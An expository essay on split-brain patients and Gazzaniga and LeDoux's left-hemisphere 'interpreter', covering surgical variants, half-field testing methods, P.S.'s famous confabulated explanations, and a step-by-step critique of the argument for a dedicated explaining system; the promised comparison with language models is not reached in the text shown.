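# The left-hemisphere interpreter in split-brain patients, and whether language models have a counterpart

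## How a divided brain is questioned one half at a time

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres joining the two cerebral hemispheres. *The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions* estimates that it contains about 200 million fibres. People who have had this operation are called split-brain patients. Both of their hemispheres go on working, but much of the information that reaches one no longer reaches the other. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have used this to question one hemisphere at a time. Patients sometimes gave fluent but false reasons for what their left hands had just done. From such replies, the American researchers Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that produces explanations of events, including the person's own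 actions and feelings.

Very little of this shows in daily life. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* lists "social ordinariness" as one of four features that summarise the condition. In company the patients seem much like anyone else, and only sensitive tests reveal the deficits. The patients also say they feel unchanged, according to *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about how to interpret the evidence. Nearly everything in this field therefore depends on how the tests work.

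### The operation and its variants

A seizure can start in one part of the brain and spread. Cutting the callosum removes the main route from one hemisphere to the other, which keeps the seizure smaller and the patient safer. Surgeons reserved the operation for people whom drugs had not helped, and they now rarely cut the whole callosum. The operation can work very well. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes four German patients. Two had no seizures afterwards, and a third had 98% fewer drop seizures, the kind that throw a person to the ground. The fourth improved by only 20%.

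The term "split-brain" covers several operations. In a callosotomy, the surgeon cuts only the corpus callosum. In a commissurotomy, the surgeon also cuts smaller connections between the hemispheres, the anterior and hippocampal commissures. Writers often confuse the two terms. Both operations leave the two sides of the brain connected through structures beneath the cortex.

A section can also be partial, either by design (some surgeons cut the callosum in two stages, months or years apart) or because a few fibres were missed. The effects depend largely on which fibres survive. According to *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, patients whose section includes the back of the callosum show a disconnection syndrome, a failure to pass information between the hemispheres, whereas only specific tests reveal any effect of a cut confined to the front. In one of the German patients, the surgeon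 left about a centimetre at the very back, the part called the splenium. Nearly six years later, Bekir and colleagues found no disconnection in him on any task of vision, touch, language or spatial construction, while the three patients with complete sections all showed it. All four had kept their smaller commissures, so those cannot explain the difference.

This is a reason to be careful with older cases, because many of these patients had their operations before good brain imaging existed. L.B., one of the most studied patients, had three scans after surgery. Two showed a "small patch of filmy substances" near the splenium, and only the latest showed that the callosum had been completely cut (Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga, 1994, *The disconnection syndrome*). Spared fibres do not always prevent split-brain effects, though. V.P., another well-known patient, has some at both ends of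 her callosum and still behaves in most respects like a person with none.

### A half-field trial, step by step

The standard method relies on how the brain divides the visual scene. Whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at goes, from both eyes, to the right hemisphere, and whatever lies to the right goes to the left hemisphere. Each eye takes in both sides of the scene, so the division is by side of the scene rather than by eye. The sorting happens at the optic chiasm, a crossing behind the eyes.

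In the 1950s the brain researcher Roger Sperry and his colleagues had studied the same operation in cats and monkeys. In the animals they could also cut the optic chiasm, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. Human patients still had an intact chiasm, so covering one eye would not have kept the picture from either hemisphere. As LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) recount in *A little history goes a long way*, Gazzaniga, then Sperry's student at the California Institute of Technology, had to find another way. He used half-field presentation, projecting the picture to one side of the patient's gaze and removing it after about a quarter of a second.

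The exposure is short so that the patient has no time to look towards the picture. If the patient glances left at a picture on the left, it falls at the centre of the gaze or to the right of it, so the left hemisphere receives it and the trial is useless. Seymour and colleagues took several precautions against this. Their patient J.W. sat with his chin on a rest, 57 centimetres from a screen. A fixation point appeared, a beep followed half a second later, and then digits flashed for about 150 milliseconds, well away from the point. When both digits were to appear on the same side, the computer varied the side unpredictably, so that J.W. would gain nothing by looking left or right in advance. An experimenter watched his eyes throughout.

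Suppose a picture of a spoon appears on the left. The signal reaches the visual areas of the right hemisphere. In most people it would cross the callosum within moments, and they would say "a spoon". In the split-brain patient it does not cross. When the experimenter asks what was there, the patient says he saw nothing, but when asked to pick out a matching object with his left hand, he picks the spoon. If the same picture appears on the right, he names it without trouble.

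A patient who says "nothing" may mean only that they couldn't identify what appeared, since patients can often tell that something appeared, and where. How much the speaking hemisphere lacks is a large, separate question.

A patient might fail to name the spoon because they are half blind on that side or have misunderstood the task, so researchers compare two kinds of trial. On uncrossed trials, the same hemisphere receives the stimulus and controls the response, while on crossed trials one hemisphere receives the stimulus and the other must respond. Bekir and colleagues count a patient as disconnected on a task only if they score above chance on uncrossed trials and at chance on crossed ones. With her eyes covered, their patient T.J. located all 26 touches on her fingers when she responded with the touched hand, but only 4 of 30 when she responded with the other hand. Later, when a tester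 put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she insisted that she felt nothing there. The touch trials rule out a numb hand, so the feeling must not have reached the hemisphere that was speaking.

The comparison can also give a reason to discount a result. Seymour and colleagues tested D.R. on matching digits, and she scored no better than chance with one digit on each side of the screen. But she also scored at chance with both digits on the left, where no information had to cross between the hemispheres. Her right hemisphere may have been unable to do the task, so her failure with one digit on each side is not evidence that the cut kept the hemispheres from sharing information.

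### Speech on one side, hands on both

In most people the left hemisphere produces speech. Clinicians can check this before surgery with the Wada test, which briefly anaesthetises one hemisphere at a time to see whether the patient can still talk. All four German patients turned out to have their language areas on the left. Once the callosum is severed, a spoken answer draws on what the left hemisphere has received directly and anything that reaches it by another route. A patient who says "I saw nothing" is accurately reporting what his left hemisphere saw.

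It is less clear how much language the right hemisphere has. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), Gazzaniga wrote that his first three patients had misled him. Their right hemispheres could match words to pictures and even spell, but he came to think that most people's cannot manage even rudimentary language. De Haan and colleagues judge that the right hemisphere seems well able to follow complicated instructions. They and Gazzaniga probably differ partly because they have different patients in mind. T.J.'s left hand followed only 4 of 12 spoken instructions to make a gesture but copied all 9 gestures that the examiner showed her, so her difficulty was with the words rather than the movements. J.W., by contrast, began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after his operation.

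Because of this variation, experiments on explanation can use a written command flashed on the left to start an action only in patients whose right hemisphere can read. Gazzaniga himself later estimated that such patients are unusual. Experiments that flash pictures instead don't require the right hemisphere to read.

The common textbook rule that each hemisphere controls the opposite hand is roughly true of the fingers, but both hemispheres can move the upper part of either arm. A broad pointing gesture is therefore weaker evidence of which hemisphere is in charge than a fine finger movement is.

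Even for finger movements, the textbook rule that each hemisphere controls the opposite hand doesn't hold completely. Seymour and colleagues flashed two digits on the left and had J.W. press one of two buttons for "same" or "different". He was right 99.0% of the time with his left hand and 87.2% with his right, though under the rule he should have been guessing with his right. When one digit appeared on each side, he fell to chance with either hand (47.6% and 53.6%, where guessing gives 50%). His perception was thus much more clearly divided than his responses. The right hemisphere might have some control of the right hand, or the answer might have crossed by another path even though the digits could not. De Haan and colleagues consider the question unsettled because there is good evidence that each hemisphere helps move the arm on its own side, but none that it can purposefully control that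 hand by itself.

This is presumably part of why Corballis (2010), himself one of the researchers who found signs of integration between the half-fields, holds that half-field studies give the cleanest evidence of disconnection. The side on which a picture appears is a fairly reliable guide to which hemisphere received it, more reliable than the answering hand is as a guide to which hemisphere replied.

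### A very small number of people

Two groups of American patients dominate the literature. The first comes from California, where the surgeons Joseph Bogen and Philip Vogel operated from the early 1960s and Sperry and Gazzaniga did the testing. Its patients, including L.B., N.G., A.A. and R.Y., had commissurotomies. The second is the Dartmouth or East Coast series, which Gazzaniga began to study in the early 1970s and which includes P.S., J.W., V.P. and D.R. Unlike the California patients, the last three kept their anterior commissures.

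De Haan and colleagues counted 2,848 publications under the search term "split-brain", but fewer than a dozen patients supplied most of the data. Many more had the operation, but few of them had both a clean surgical cut and a brain healthy enough for long testing sessions. Some claims rest on even fewer patients. Seymour and colleagues found that most of the evidence that split hemispheres can share abstract information came from two patients, L.B. and N.G.

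A single patient can establish that something is possible, and these patients served as their own controls over hundreds of trials, so the evidence is stronger than their number suggests. There are too few of them, however, to establish how common a finding is. All of them had also lived with severe epilepsy before surgery, and LeDoux and colleagues leave open whether the illness had already reorganised some of their brains. The German patients are therefore also valuable as a new group in which to check the old findings.

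### What counts as confabulation

The patient P.S. could read with both hemispheres but speak only from the left. In one trial, Gazzaniga's team flashed the command "stand up" to his right hemisphere, and he stood. When they asked him why, he said he had needed to stretch. LeDoux, who helped propose the interpreter, and his colleagues call the reply "pure confabulation" because the left hemisphere had no access to the instruction. A similar reply about a shovel has become the most famous of the series.

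Confabulation is a false account that a person gives without intending to deceive and without knowing that it is made up. A liar disbelieves what he says and wants someone else to believe it. A person who guesses knows that he does not know; if P.S. had said "perhaps I wanted to stretch", that would have been a sensible guess. Honest error is harder to distinguish from confabulation because it is also sincere and false, but it has a different source. Someone who misremembers the day of a meeting draws on a memory that did record the day, but recalls it wrongly. If P.S.'s left hemisphere really had no trace of the command, he had no memory of it to get wrong. He supplied a reason and believed it was the one he had acted on.

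It is not always easy to tell the interpreter's explanations from honest mistakes. T.J., using her right hand, could not arrange coloured cubes to copy a simple pattern, and after some effort she claimed that something was wrong with her vision. She then completed most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues suggest that her remark may have come from the interpreter, though they admit that the observation is anecdotal. Honest error would explain the remark just as well, since a person who keeps failing at a visual puzzle has some reason to suspect her eyes.

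Calling a reply confabulation therefore makes two claims about the speaker. The first is that the speaker does not know the true cause. Experimenters can arrange this, as far as the half-field method allows, because they planted the cause themselves. The second is that the speaker is sincere. The evidence for sincerity is mostly that the patients answered promptly and without hedging. This is some evidence, but people often state a guess without a "perhaps" when asked a direct question.

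Even if the replies were confabulations, they might not reveal a dedicated system for explaining. Anyone who can talk, notice what their body is doing and reason about the situation might produce such a reply. Gazzaniga and LeDoux's proposal becomes distinctive when read as a claim that such a system exists, and that a person could in principle lose it while keeping speech, perception and general reasoning.

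## What patients said when asked why

For years, researchers rarely asked split-brain patients why they had done something. They asked what a patient had seen, or had the patient point to it, and compared the answers from the two hemispheres. In *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* (2011), Gazzaniga said that he and LeDoux "finally got around to asking" patients for their reasons 25 years into the work. The gap seems to have been closer to 15 years, since he began testing patients in about 1961 and he and LeDoux had published replies by 1978. Even so, the patients behind the classic findings on divided perception were mostly not asked for reasons in those early years, so nobody knows what they would have said.

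The replies first appeared in *Language, Praxis, and the Right Hemisphere*, a 1977 paper in the journal *Neurology* by Gazzaniga, LeDoux and the neurosurgeon Donald Wilson, and in Gazzaniga and LeDoux's book *The Integrated Mind* (1978). The book's chapter on consciousness, *On the Mechanisms of Mind*, cites the paper. Most readers know the replies from later retellings, many by Gazzaniga himself, and the retellings don't always agree.

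### Patient P.S.

P.S. was a right-handed boy who, at about age two, had severe convulsions that started in the left temporal region of his brain. He then seemed to develop normally until he was ten, when the seizures came back and resisted treatment. Surgeons cut his whole corpus callosum in January 1976.

Afterwards, researchers found more language in his right hemisphere than they had found in any other split-brain patient's. P.S. could use it to understand spoken and written words and to answer by arranging letter tiles. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) used this to ask questions that only the right hemisphere received in full. P.S. sat about a metre from a screen and looked at a dot. The examiner said, for instance, "Who blank?", and a projector then flashed the missing words, "are you?", to the left of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds. P.S. spelled his answers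 from two complete alphabets of Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand and with occasional help from his right.

He spelled his name, "Paul". For his favourite girl he spelled "Liz", his girlfriend's name, and for his favourite hobby "car". For his favourite person he spelled "Henry Wi Fozi", an attempt at Henry Winkler, the actor who played Fonzie on television. Asked what tomorrow was, he spelled "Sunday". Asked what job he would choose, he spelled "automobile race", but in speech he often said that he would be a draftsman, and he said so again shortly after the session.

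LeDoux and colleagues, retelling this in 2020, gave the spelled answer as "race car driver". The ambition is the same, but the retelling replaces an odd phrase with a proper job title. The change is harmless, but LeDoux took part in the original work, so there is reason to be cautious about the exact wording of the other replies too.

P.S. could not name the flashed words on any of these trials. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga took this as confirmation that his left hemisphere had no access to them. These failures also mean that P.S. did not always give a fluent, confident answer about what his right hemisphere had seen.

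The trials in *A Divided Mind* show that P.S.'s right hemisphere could understand a written question and that he could answer from it with preferences and plans, so it could also understand a written command. He wasn't asked to explain an action in any of these trials. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga called him a "special case" who showed what can exist rather than what normally does.

### The claw and the shovel

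The most famous reply also came from P.S., though many retellings leave him unnamed. The projector showed him two pictures at once. A chicken's claw on the right reached his left hemisphere, and a snowy scene on the left reached his right hemisphere. He then had to point to the cards in front of him whose pictures went with what he had just seen. Both hemispheres could see all the cards, according to the university teaching page *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*.

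He correctly pointed to a chicken with his right hand, to match the claw, and to a shovel with his left, to match the snow.

The experimenter then asked P.S. why. His left hemisphere had received the picture of the claw, and it could now receive the sight of the chicken card, the shovel card and his left hand pointing at the shovel. The only relevant thing it had not received was the picture of the snow. In the version that *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) gives, he began, "Oh, that's simple." He then explained that the claw belonged with the chicken, and that a shovel was needed for cleaning out the chicken shed.

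The first half of his answer is true, since he had seen a claw and picked the chicken to match it. But the part about the shovel is wrong, because his right hemisphere had picked it in response to the snow.

Other versions differ in mostly trivial ways. In the main text of his Scientific American article, Gazzaniga describes four pictures placed in front of the patient, but in a caption he describes four for each hemisphere. In another caption, which The Planetary Society reproduces, he omits "that's simple". In MPR News' *The roots of consciousness* (2017), he begins the reply with "Well" and speaks of the right eye and the left eye where he must mean the two sides of the screen.

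The question also differs between accounts, and that difference matters more. In Scientific American, the experimenters ask why the left hand is pointing to the shovel. In Marinsek and colleagues' account, the experimenter asks why the patient selected each item. On MPR News, Gazzaniga recalls asking, "sort of confrontationally", why P.S. had pointed to the chicken and the shovel.

To answer a question about the left hand alone, P.S. needed a fact that his left hemisphere lacked. He could partly answer a question about both choices, and that question invited a single story covering both. His reply fits the joint question better, because it begins with the chicken, which someone who had asked only about the shovel would not need to hear about. A confrontational tone might also have made "I don't know" harder to say. The answer about the shovel is still untrue, but P.S. may have had more encouragement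 to give it than the shortest versions of the story suggest.

The retellings agree on his manner. Gazzaniga wrote that the explanation came "quick as a flash", and Marinsek and colleagues call it quick and confident. According to *Experiments With Subjects Who Have Had Their Corpus Callosum Severed*, a university course page, he stated it as fact, not as a guess. None of these accounts gives a response time or compares his manner here with his manner when he answered correctly or was openly guessing.

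### Written commands

The experimenters could also prompt P.S. to act by flashing a one-word command on the left. After he carried it out, they asked aloud, "Why did you do that?" These trials grew out of the work on language and praxis (carrying out purposeful movements) in the 1977 *Neurology* paper.

Accounts differ on how a patient explained standing up after his right hemisphere was instructed to. In LeDoux's account, P.S. said that he had needed to stretch. Marinsek and colleagues, one of whom is Gazzaniga, report that a patient, whom they don't name, insisted that he was thirsty and wanted a drink. There may have been two trials, perhaps with two patients, or one trial remembered in two ways. Gazzaniga has also described a patient who was told to walk and said that he was going to get a Coke, so the drink may have come from that story. LeDoux worked with P.S. at the time, which is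 some reason to prefer his version, but he gave it in 2020, more than forty years later.

Both answers are ordinary reasons for getting up, and either would support the same conclusion. The discrepancy matters if someone uses the exact words as evidence, for instance to judge whether the patient hedged. People tend to leave out words like "maybe" or "I guess" when they retell a story many times.

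The patient's reply after the command "laugh" is harder to classify. He laughed, and when the experimenters asked why, he said, "Oh...you guys are really something." The word on the screen had started the laughter, and his reply leaves that out. But he may also have found it funny that adults were flashing words at him and asking him solemn questions, particularly once he was already laughing, so his reply isn't obviously false as an account of why he kept laughing.

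*Experiments With Subjects Who Have Had Their Corpus Callosum Severed* also describes a trial with the word "rub". The patient's left hand scratched the back of his right hand, and he then said "Oh...itch." The experimenters had asked him what the command was, not why he had scratched, although writers sometimes group this trial with the others. He therefore knew that there had been a command, and he apparently came close to the word by working it out from the movement. If the patient who stood up also knew that the experimenters were flashing commands, he could sensibly have replied, "I suppose you told me to." His answer about stretching would then be more surprising than the same answer from someone who had no idea what the test involved.

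In Discover's *The last of the split brain patients*, Gazzaniga also recalls flashing "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, then asking the patient to draw what he had seen. The patient drew a smiling face with his right hand. When asked why, he wondered aloud whether Gazzaniga would have preferred a sad one, and added, "Who wants a sad face around?"

The patient's answer is weaker evidence of confabulation than it looks. He drew with his right hand, which the left hemisphere usually controls, and that hemisphere had received only "face", yet the drawing had a smile. Perhaps the right hemisphere had some control over the right hand, or perhaps "smile" had reached the left hemisphere by some other path, in which case he knew the cause. His answer is also more of a joke than an explanation. He defended a smiling face as the better thing to draw, which he could have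 done without any view about what had made him draw one.

### Feelings without a known cause

Gazzaniga and LeDoux's proposal covers feelings as well as actions. Some early observations came from P.S., though nobody induced his moods. In the first of two tests, he rated 16 words from 1 (good) to 7 (bad). Each word appeared on one side or the other, and he then pointed to a number. His right hemisphere consistently rated the words more negatively than his left did. About a month later, he rated 16 words with personal meaning on a five-point scale of liking. The two hemispheres gave 12 of them the same rating and differed by more than one step only on "dope", which the right hemisphere rated three steps more favourably.

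On the day his hemispheres' ratings agreed, P.S. was calm and easy to deal with. On a day when they disagreed, he was hyperactive, aggressive and hard to manage. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga wrote that it was "as if each mental system could read the emotional differences" in the other, and that the discord had made him anxious. This comparison covers too few days to support much. A bad day could have caused both the gloomy ratings and the difficult behaviour, or the ratings might have differed because the words and the scale had changed. More importantly, *A Divided Mind* contains no explanation by P.S. of why he felt as he did, although each hemisphere described his mood when asked (he spelled "good" from the right and later gave "silly" from the left).

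The standard example of a rationalised feeling comes from V.P., another patient Gazzaniga tested. In *The Social Brain* (1985), he describes showing her right hemisphere a film in which one person throws another into a fire. She could report little more than a white flash. She said she felt scared but didn't really know why, then suggested that perhaps she disliked the room, or Gazzaniga was making her nervous.

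V.P. looked for a cause among the things she could see, much as P.S. did with the shovel. But she also said she did not know, and she offered her suggestions as possibilities. Her answer was therefore closer to an honest guess than to confabulation. The guess was reasonable, since strange rooms and persistent examiners do sometimes make people nervous.

Dahlia Zaidel's *A View of the World from a Split-Brain Perspective* describes a case from California in which a young man was naming simple shapes flashed to either side. He named those on the right without trouble, but guessed at those on the left or said that he could not name them. When a swastika appeared on the left, he sat back at once and exclaimed, "What was this that you just showed me!" The experimenter asked what he thought it was, and he called it "a terrible thing, an awful thing". He could never name it or even guess what it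 was.

His left hemisphere seems to have had access to the feeling, or at least to its effects on his body, but not to the picture that had caused it. He correctly blamed something he had just been shown, rather than the room or the experimenter. The experimenter suggested some of his later answers by remarking that he hadn't liked it and asking whether it was good or bad. But he exclaimed before any prompting, and the experimenter had not expected a strong reaction to any of the pictures.

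### How often patients explained, guessed or admitted ignorance

Nobody appears to have published how often split-brain patients gave false explanations for their actions. The accounts do not include how many times experimenters asked P.S. or anyone else why they had done something, how many false explanations followed, or how often a patient said "I don't know". LeDoux and colleagues come closest to giving a frequency when they say that P.S. "routinely took things in stride" and told a tale that made sense of the action.

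"Routinely" is LeDoux's impression, though he was there and it presumably reflects many trials. The chicken shed anecdote would read the same whether P.S. explained himself every time or gave that one good answer and shrugged at twenty other questions. People who give talks and write books also tell the best stories, so there has been some selection since. Discover introduces the smiling face as one of Gazzaniga's "favourite examples".

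The number of patients who gave these explanations is equally uncertain. P.S. gave most of the early replies, V.P. gave the one about the frightening film, and several retellings mention only "a patient". The explanations clearly come from more than one person, but it would be risky to assume many more than a handful. Nobody seems to have asked a series of patients the same question in the same way.

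There is better evidence that patients can admit ignorance. Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, a textbook chapter, describes patients who fail to name a picture but then choose the right object, such as a spoon, with the left hand. If the experimenter says "Correct!", a patient might ask how he could have picked the right object when he doesn't know what he saw. The "might" suggests that this is a typical exchange and not a transcript. Still, the patient's puzzlement is nearly the opposite of P.S.'s reply, since he could easily have claimed that he simply felt like choosing the spoon.

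Zaidel had known the California patients for over 25 years, and she writes that they had never shown any sign of confabulating in ordinary conversation. Their stories about their own lives were relevant and seemed complete. They gave false answers when a picture had gone only to the right hemisphere and the examiner asked them to name it. She calls these answers "confabulations or 'guesses'" and does not count the two separately. The California patient N.G., for example, would say "red" when a green light had appeared on her left, and Gazzaniga describes her as guessing.

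Zaidel's observation limits how far the laboratory replies generalise. If these patients had been inventing reasons all day, people who saw them for decades should have noticed some of it. But this is weaker evidence than it first appears, because in ordinary life no experimenter has planted the true cause of an action. A listener can't check whether "I needed to stretch" is right, and so wouldn't notice a plausible false reason.

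The same patients sometimes refused to take responsibility for their left hands. Zaidel quotes remarks such as "it has a mind of it's own". One patient complained that the left hand took the cigarette out of their mouth, and another that it turned off the tap the right hand had just turned on. Zaidel places most of these remarks in the first few months after surgery, though milder conflicts between the hands could last for years. In the laboratory, when one woman couldn't name an object she was feeling with her left hand, she would slap that hand lightly with her right and say something like "Bad, bad hand this one." Zaidel infers that the left hemisphere's processes were dominant at that moment, because the right hand did the slapping.

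The first California patient, W.J., had the worst of these conflicts. His left hand might seize a doorknob as he walked through a door, and he would have to knock it loose with his right. He was not a typical case, since he also had frontal damage from war wounds, which Gazzaniga thinks was partly responsible for the conflicts.

Like P.S., these patients saw their left hands do something that their left hemispheres had not started. But they said that the hand had done it, rather than claiming that they had wanted to smoke less or save water. The difference may lie in whether the action fits what the person is already trying to do. P.S. had agreed to point at cards, and pointing at a shovel fit that task. Someone who has just turned on a tap because she wants water can't so easily claim that she also wanted it off. The circumstances also differed, because the California patients complained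 spontaneously and P.S. was answering a direct question. No published experiment seems to have varied these factors separately, for example by asking "why?" after an action that plainly went against the patient's own aims.

### What kind of mistake each reply contains

The clearest examples of a false cause come from the replies to commands. When P.S. said that he had stood up because he needed to stretch, he left out the cause that the experimenters knew about, which was the command. He may have been stiff from sitting, but he had already been sitting there, and he stood up when the word appeared. "You guys are really something" is another example, though the patient may also have found the experimenters funny. "Itch" is not, because it answered a question about a word rather than about why he acted.

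P.S.'s reply about the shovel plausibly links two things he could see, a chicken and a shovel, so he did not have to invent a need, a memory or a sensation. What he said about shovels and chicken sheds is true as a remark about what shovels are for. It is false only as an explanation of why his left hand had pointed, which is how the experimenters took it and probably how he meant it. The most famous trial is therefore a less clear example of confabulation than the trial with "stand up".

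V.P. rationalised a real feeling. She felt fear without knowing what she was afraid of, and tentatively suggested possibilities. The swastika patient also didn't know what the feeling was about, but suggested nothing. Patients therefore did not always invent a reason for a feeling whose cause had reached only the right hemisphere.

The evidence that patients gave outright false causes therefore depends most on the trials with written commands, and the retellings of those trials differ on what the patient said.

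## The argument from false explanations to an interpreter

Gazzaniga concluded from a small number of false replies that everyone's left hemisphere contains a system that explains what the person does and feels. He reached this view in stages, and he claimed much more in the later versions than in the earlier ones.

### How the claim grew

In 1977, LeDoux and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether P.S. had two conscious minds. They assumed that several mental systems exist side by side in a normal brain, and they asked but did not settle whether these could conflict as P.S.'s hemispheres seemed to.

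By 1978, Gazzaniga and LeDoux treated explanation as a way to reduce cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. P.S.'s left hemisphere sees his hand pointing at a shovel but doesn't know why, and supplying a reason removes the conflict. *On the Mechanisms of Mind* cites Festinger's 1957 book on dissonance and Stanley Schachter, who argued that people work out which emotion they are feeling partly from their circumstances. This early version doesn't require a special system, since anyone can experience dissonance.

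In his autobiographical essay *Michael S. Gazzaniga*, Gazzaniga describes how he arrived at the idea of the interpreter. In the early 1970s, researchers tended to give each hemisphere a single style of thought, analytic for the left and holistic for the right. He and LeDoux then found that the right hemisphere did better at a block-pattern test only when the patient had to move the blocks. The advantage disappeared when the patient only looked at the patterns and matched them. Results like this suggested to him that the brain consists of many narrow subsystems, or modules, which can produce actions and moods outside awareness. He wrote that their activities were "monitored and collated by a special system in the left hemisphere", and he cites his 1985 book *The Social Brain* for the system's name, the interpreter.

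His other definitions vary. In *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga*, he calls the left hemisphere's cardinal feature "the ability to interpret actions generated outside its realm of conscious awareness". This is a weaker claim, because people have many abilities, such as whistling, without a separate brain system for each. In the autobiographical essay, he also credits the interpreter with "managing" the modules' activity and making beliefs possible, a much larger role than commenting on what the hands have done.

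From about 2000, Gazzaniga also used the interpreter to explain why people feel like a single self, first in a review for the journal *Brain* and then in popular books. The Association for Psychological Science's *Orchestras Without a Conductor* reports a keynote in which he compared the brain to an orchestra that plays perfectly while its conductor stands still. He said the modules coordinate "more by local gossip than by central planning", and he suspected that people find this hard to believe because the interpreter combines everything into one seamless story. The essay also describes the interpreter as managing the modules, but it is difficult to see how it could if nothing conducts them. He was more tentative in the interview, where he said that "maybe since we have our interpreter listening to ourselves too, we think it's unified".

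### The argument in six steps

Gazzaniga's reasoning, with some of the steps made explicit, runs roughly as follows:

1. The right hemisphere started the action.
2. The left hemisphere, which did the talking, had no access to the cause.
3. The patient still gave a causal explanation, and gave it sincerely.
4. Giving such an explanation takes more than the ability to speak.
5. The left hemisphere therefore contains a system specialised for explaining.
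6. The same system explains behaviour in people with undivided brains.

The experimenters directly observed only a little of this. They knew which picture had appeared on which side, saw which card each hand pointed to, and heard what the patient said. On other trials, they heard him fail to name pictures on his left. The first three premises stay fairly close to these observations, though each adds something to them, and the last three are inferences.

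Premise 1 is usually easy to establish. The shovel went with the snow, and the snow had appeared only on the left, so the right hemisphere presumably chose the shovel. But one of Gazzaniga's examples is less straightforward. On a day when J.W. said that he couldn't control his left hand, the experimenters flashed "pink" to his right hemisphere and "bottle" to his left, then had him choose with his right hand from pictures of at least ten bottles. He immediately pointed to the pink one. Asked why, he said, "Pink is a nice color." Gazzaniga had not expected the right hand to manage this. As with the drawing of the smiling face, the right hemisphere may have guided the right hand, or some information about the word may have reached the left hemisphere. If it did, the left hemisphere could have started the action itself, and the first two premises would both be in doubt.

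The main evidence for premise 2 is that patients failed to name what had appeared on the left. This is better evidence that the left hemisphere could not identify it than that the left hemisphere had no information about it.

Premise 3 combines what the experimenters heard with a judgement about the patients' sincerity. Gazzaniga writes that his patients always understood at least something about their surgery, yet never said they had chosen a card because the information went to the other half of their brain. They could have given this explanation if they had known they were guessing, so the fact that they didn't is some evidence that they believed what they said. However, he gives no count to support "never", and he describes a partial exception. When a patient is having trouble controlling his left arm, he tends to dismiss whatever it does under the right hemisphere's direction, and the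 two-picture test is then unsuitable. Patients may therefore explain an action only when they take it to be their own.

The shovel trial offers no evidence for premise 4, because P.S. could speak only from his left hemisphere and there was no second speaker to compare it with. V.P. allows a comparison, because she later began to speak from her right hemisphere. When the experimenters first flashed "smile" to that hemisphere and asked why she was smiling, her left hemisphere made up an answer. Two years later, her right hemisphere could tell them the real reason, but it had seen the command and so had no need to invent one. To learn whether a talking right hemisphere also makes up causes, the experimenters would have had to hide the cause from it.

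There is a gap between premises 4 and 5. Even if explaining takes more than speech, the extra ingredient might be general reasoning. P.S. had to recognise a shovel, know what people do with shovels and connect that to chickens. To show that there is a dedicated system, the argument needs a further premise, that explaining takes more than speech and general reasoning together. Gazzaniga's wording sometimes obscures this gap. Near the end of his essay, he refers to "the human inferential system, which seems to be limited to the left hemisphere". If he means the interpreter, then the same system would also work out that a match and a woodpile make a fire, one of the problems he gave to patients. A system that does all of that is a general reasoning system, even if it occupies only one hemisphere.

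Premise 6 needs evidence that people with an intact callosum also act on information they cannot report. In an undivided brain, the callosum would have carried the snow scene to the left hemisphere, and the person would have given the right reason for choosing the shovel.

Gazzaniga has some evidence of this kind. He and Gail Risse tested patients whose left hemispheres were temporarily anaesthetised. They placed an object in each patient's left hand, where the right hemisphere could still feel it. When the anaesthetic wore off a few minutes later, the patients said they didn't know what they had held, but seconds afterwards they easily pointed to the matching object with their left hands. In another study, Bruce Volpe, LeDoux and Gazzaniga tested patients with neglect, a condition in which people fail to notice things on their left, usually because of damage to the right side of the brain.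 The patients correctly judged whether two pictures, one on each side, were the same or different, but then denied having seen the one on the left.

These studies support the claim that speech can lack information that the rest of an undivided brain is using, but they don't show a system filling the gap with explanations. Risse's patients admitted ignorance about the object, and Gazzaniga doesn't report anyone asking them why they had then pointed to the right one, which would have been the natural question for testing premise 6. He also calls V.P.'s search for a reason to be frightened an extreme case of "a phenomenon that commonly occurs to all of us". He is probably right that people often misjudge why they feel as they do, but it doesn't follow that everyone does so with the same left-hemisphere system.

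### Four meanings of "dedicated"

Gazzaniga calls the interpreter a "special system" and a "module", and either term could mean at least four things. Each meaning needs different evidence, and researchers could show that one applies to the interpreter without showing that the others do.

The weakest reading of the interpreter claim is that explaining happens in one hemisphere. Testing this requires a way of answering that both hemispheres can use, such as pointing to a picture of a likely cause. Spoken answers can't test it, because in most patients they come from the left hemisphere whatever the question is. Even if only the left hemisphere could pick out causes, that would locate the ability without showing that the hemisphere has a system dedicated to explaining. The ability might be on the left because it depends on speech, which is mostly controlled there.

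A second reading is that some part of the left hemisphere is better at explaining than other brain tissue. Testing this would require giving both hemispheres the same causal problems, along with equally hard control problems that don't involve causes. The left hemisphere should do better on the causal problems and have no similar advantage on the controls. The right hemisphere would also have to do reasonably well on the controls, since otherwise its failures on the causal problems might mean only that it had not understood the task. Even a clear left-hemisphere advantage would not show that the tissue's function is to explain, just as most people's skill at threading a needle with their right hand does not show that the hand's function is to thread needles.

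"Dedicated" could also mean that the system does little except explain. Researchers might look for a region that becomes active when someone works out why a glass broke, but not when the same person describes the broken glass or solves an equally hard puzzle about something else. Disrupting the region should then impair explanation but not the other tasks. The comparison tasks are hard to choose because predicting that a glass will break draws on much the same knowledge as explaining why it did. A region that handled both might support causal reasoning in general.

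The strongest reading is that a person could lose the system and keep everything else. After a stroke, a patient might talk normally, recognise objects and do well on reasoning tests, yet be unable to explain events or her own actions. Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. By itself, this is fairly weak evidence of separate systems, because explaining may be harder than describing, and mild damage to some general capacity would then affect explanation first.

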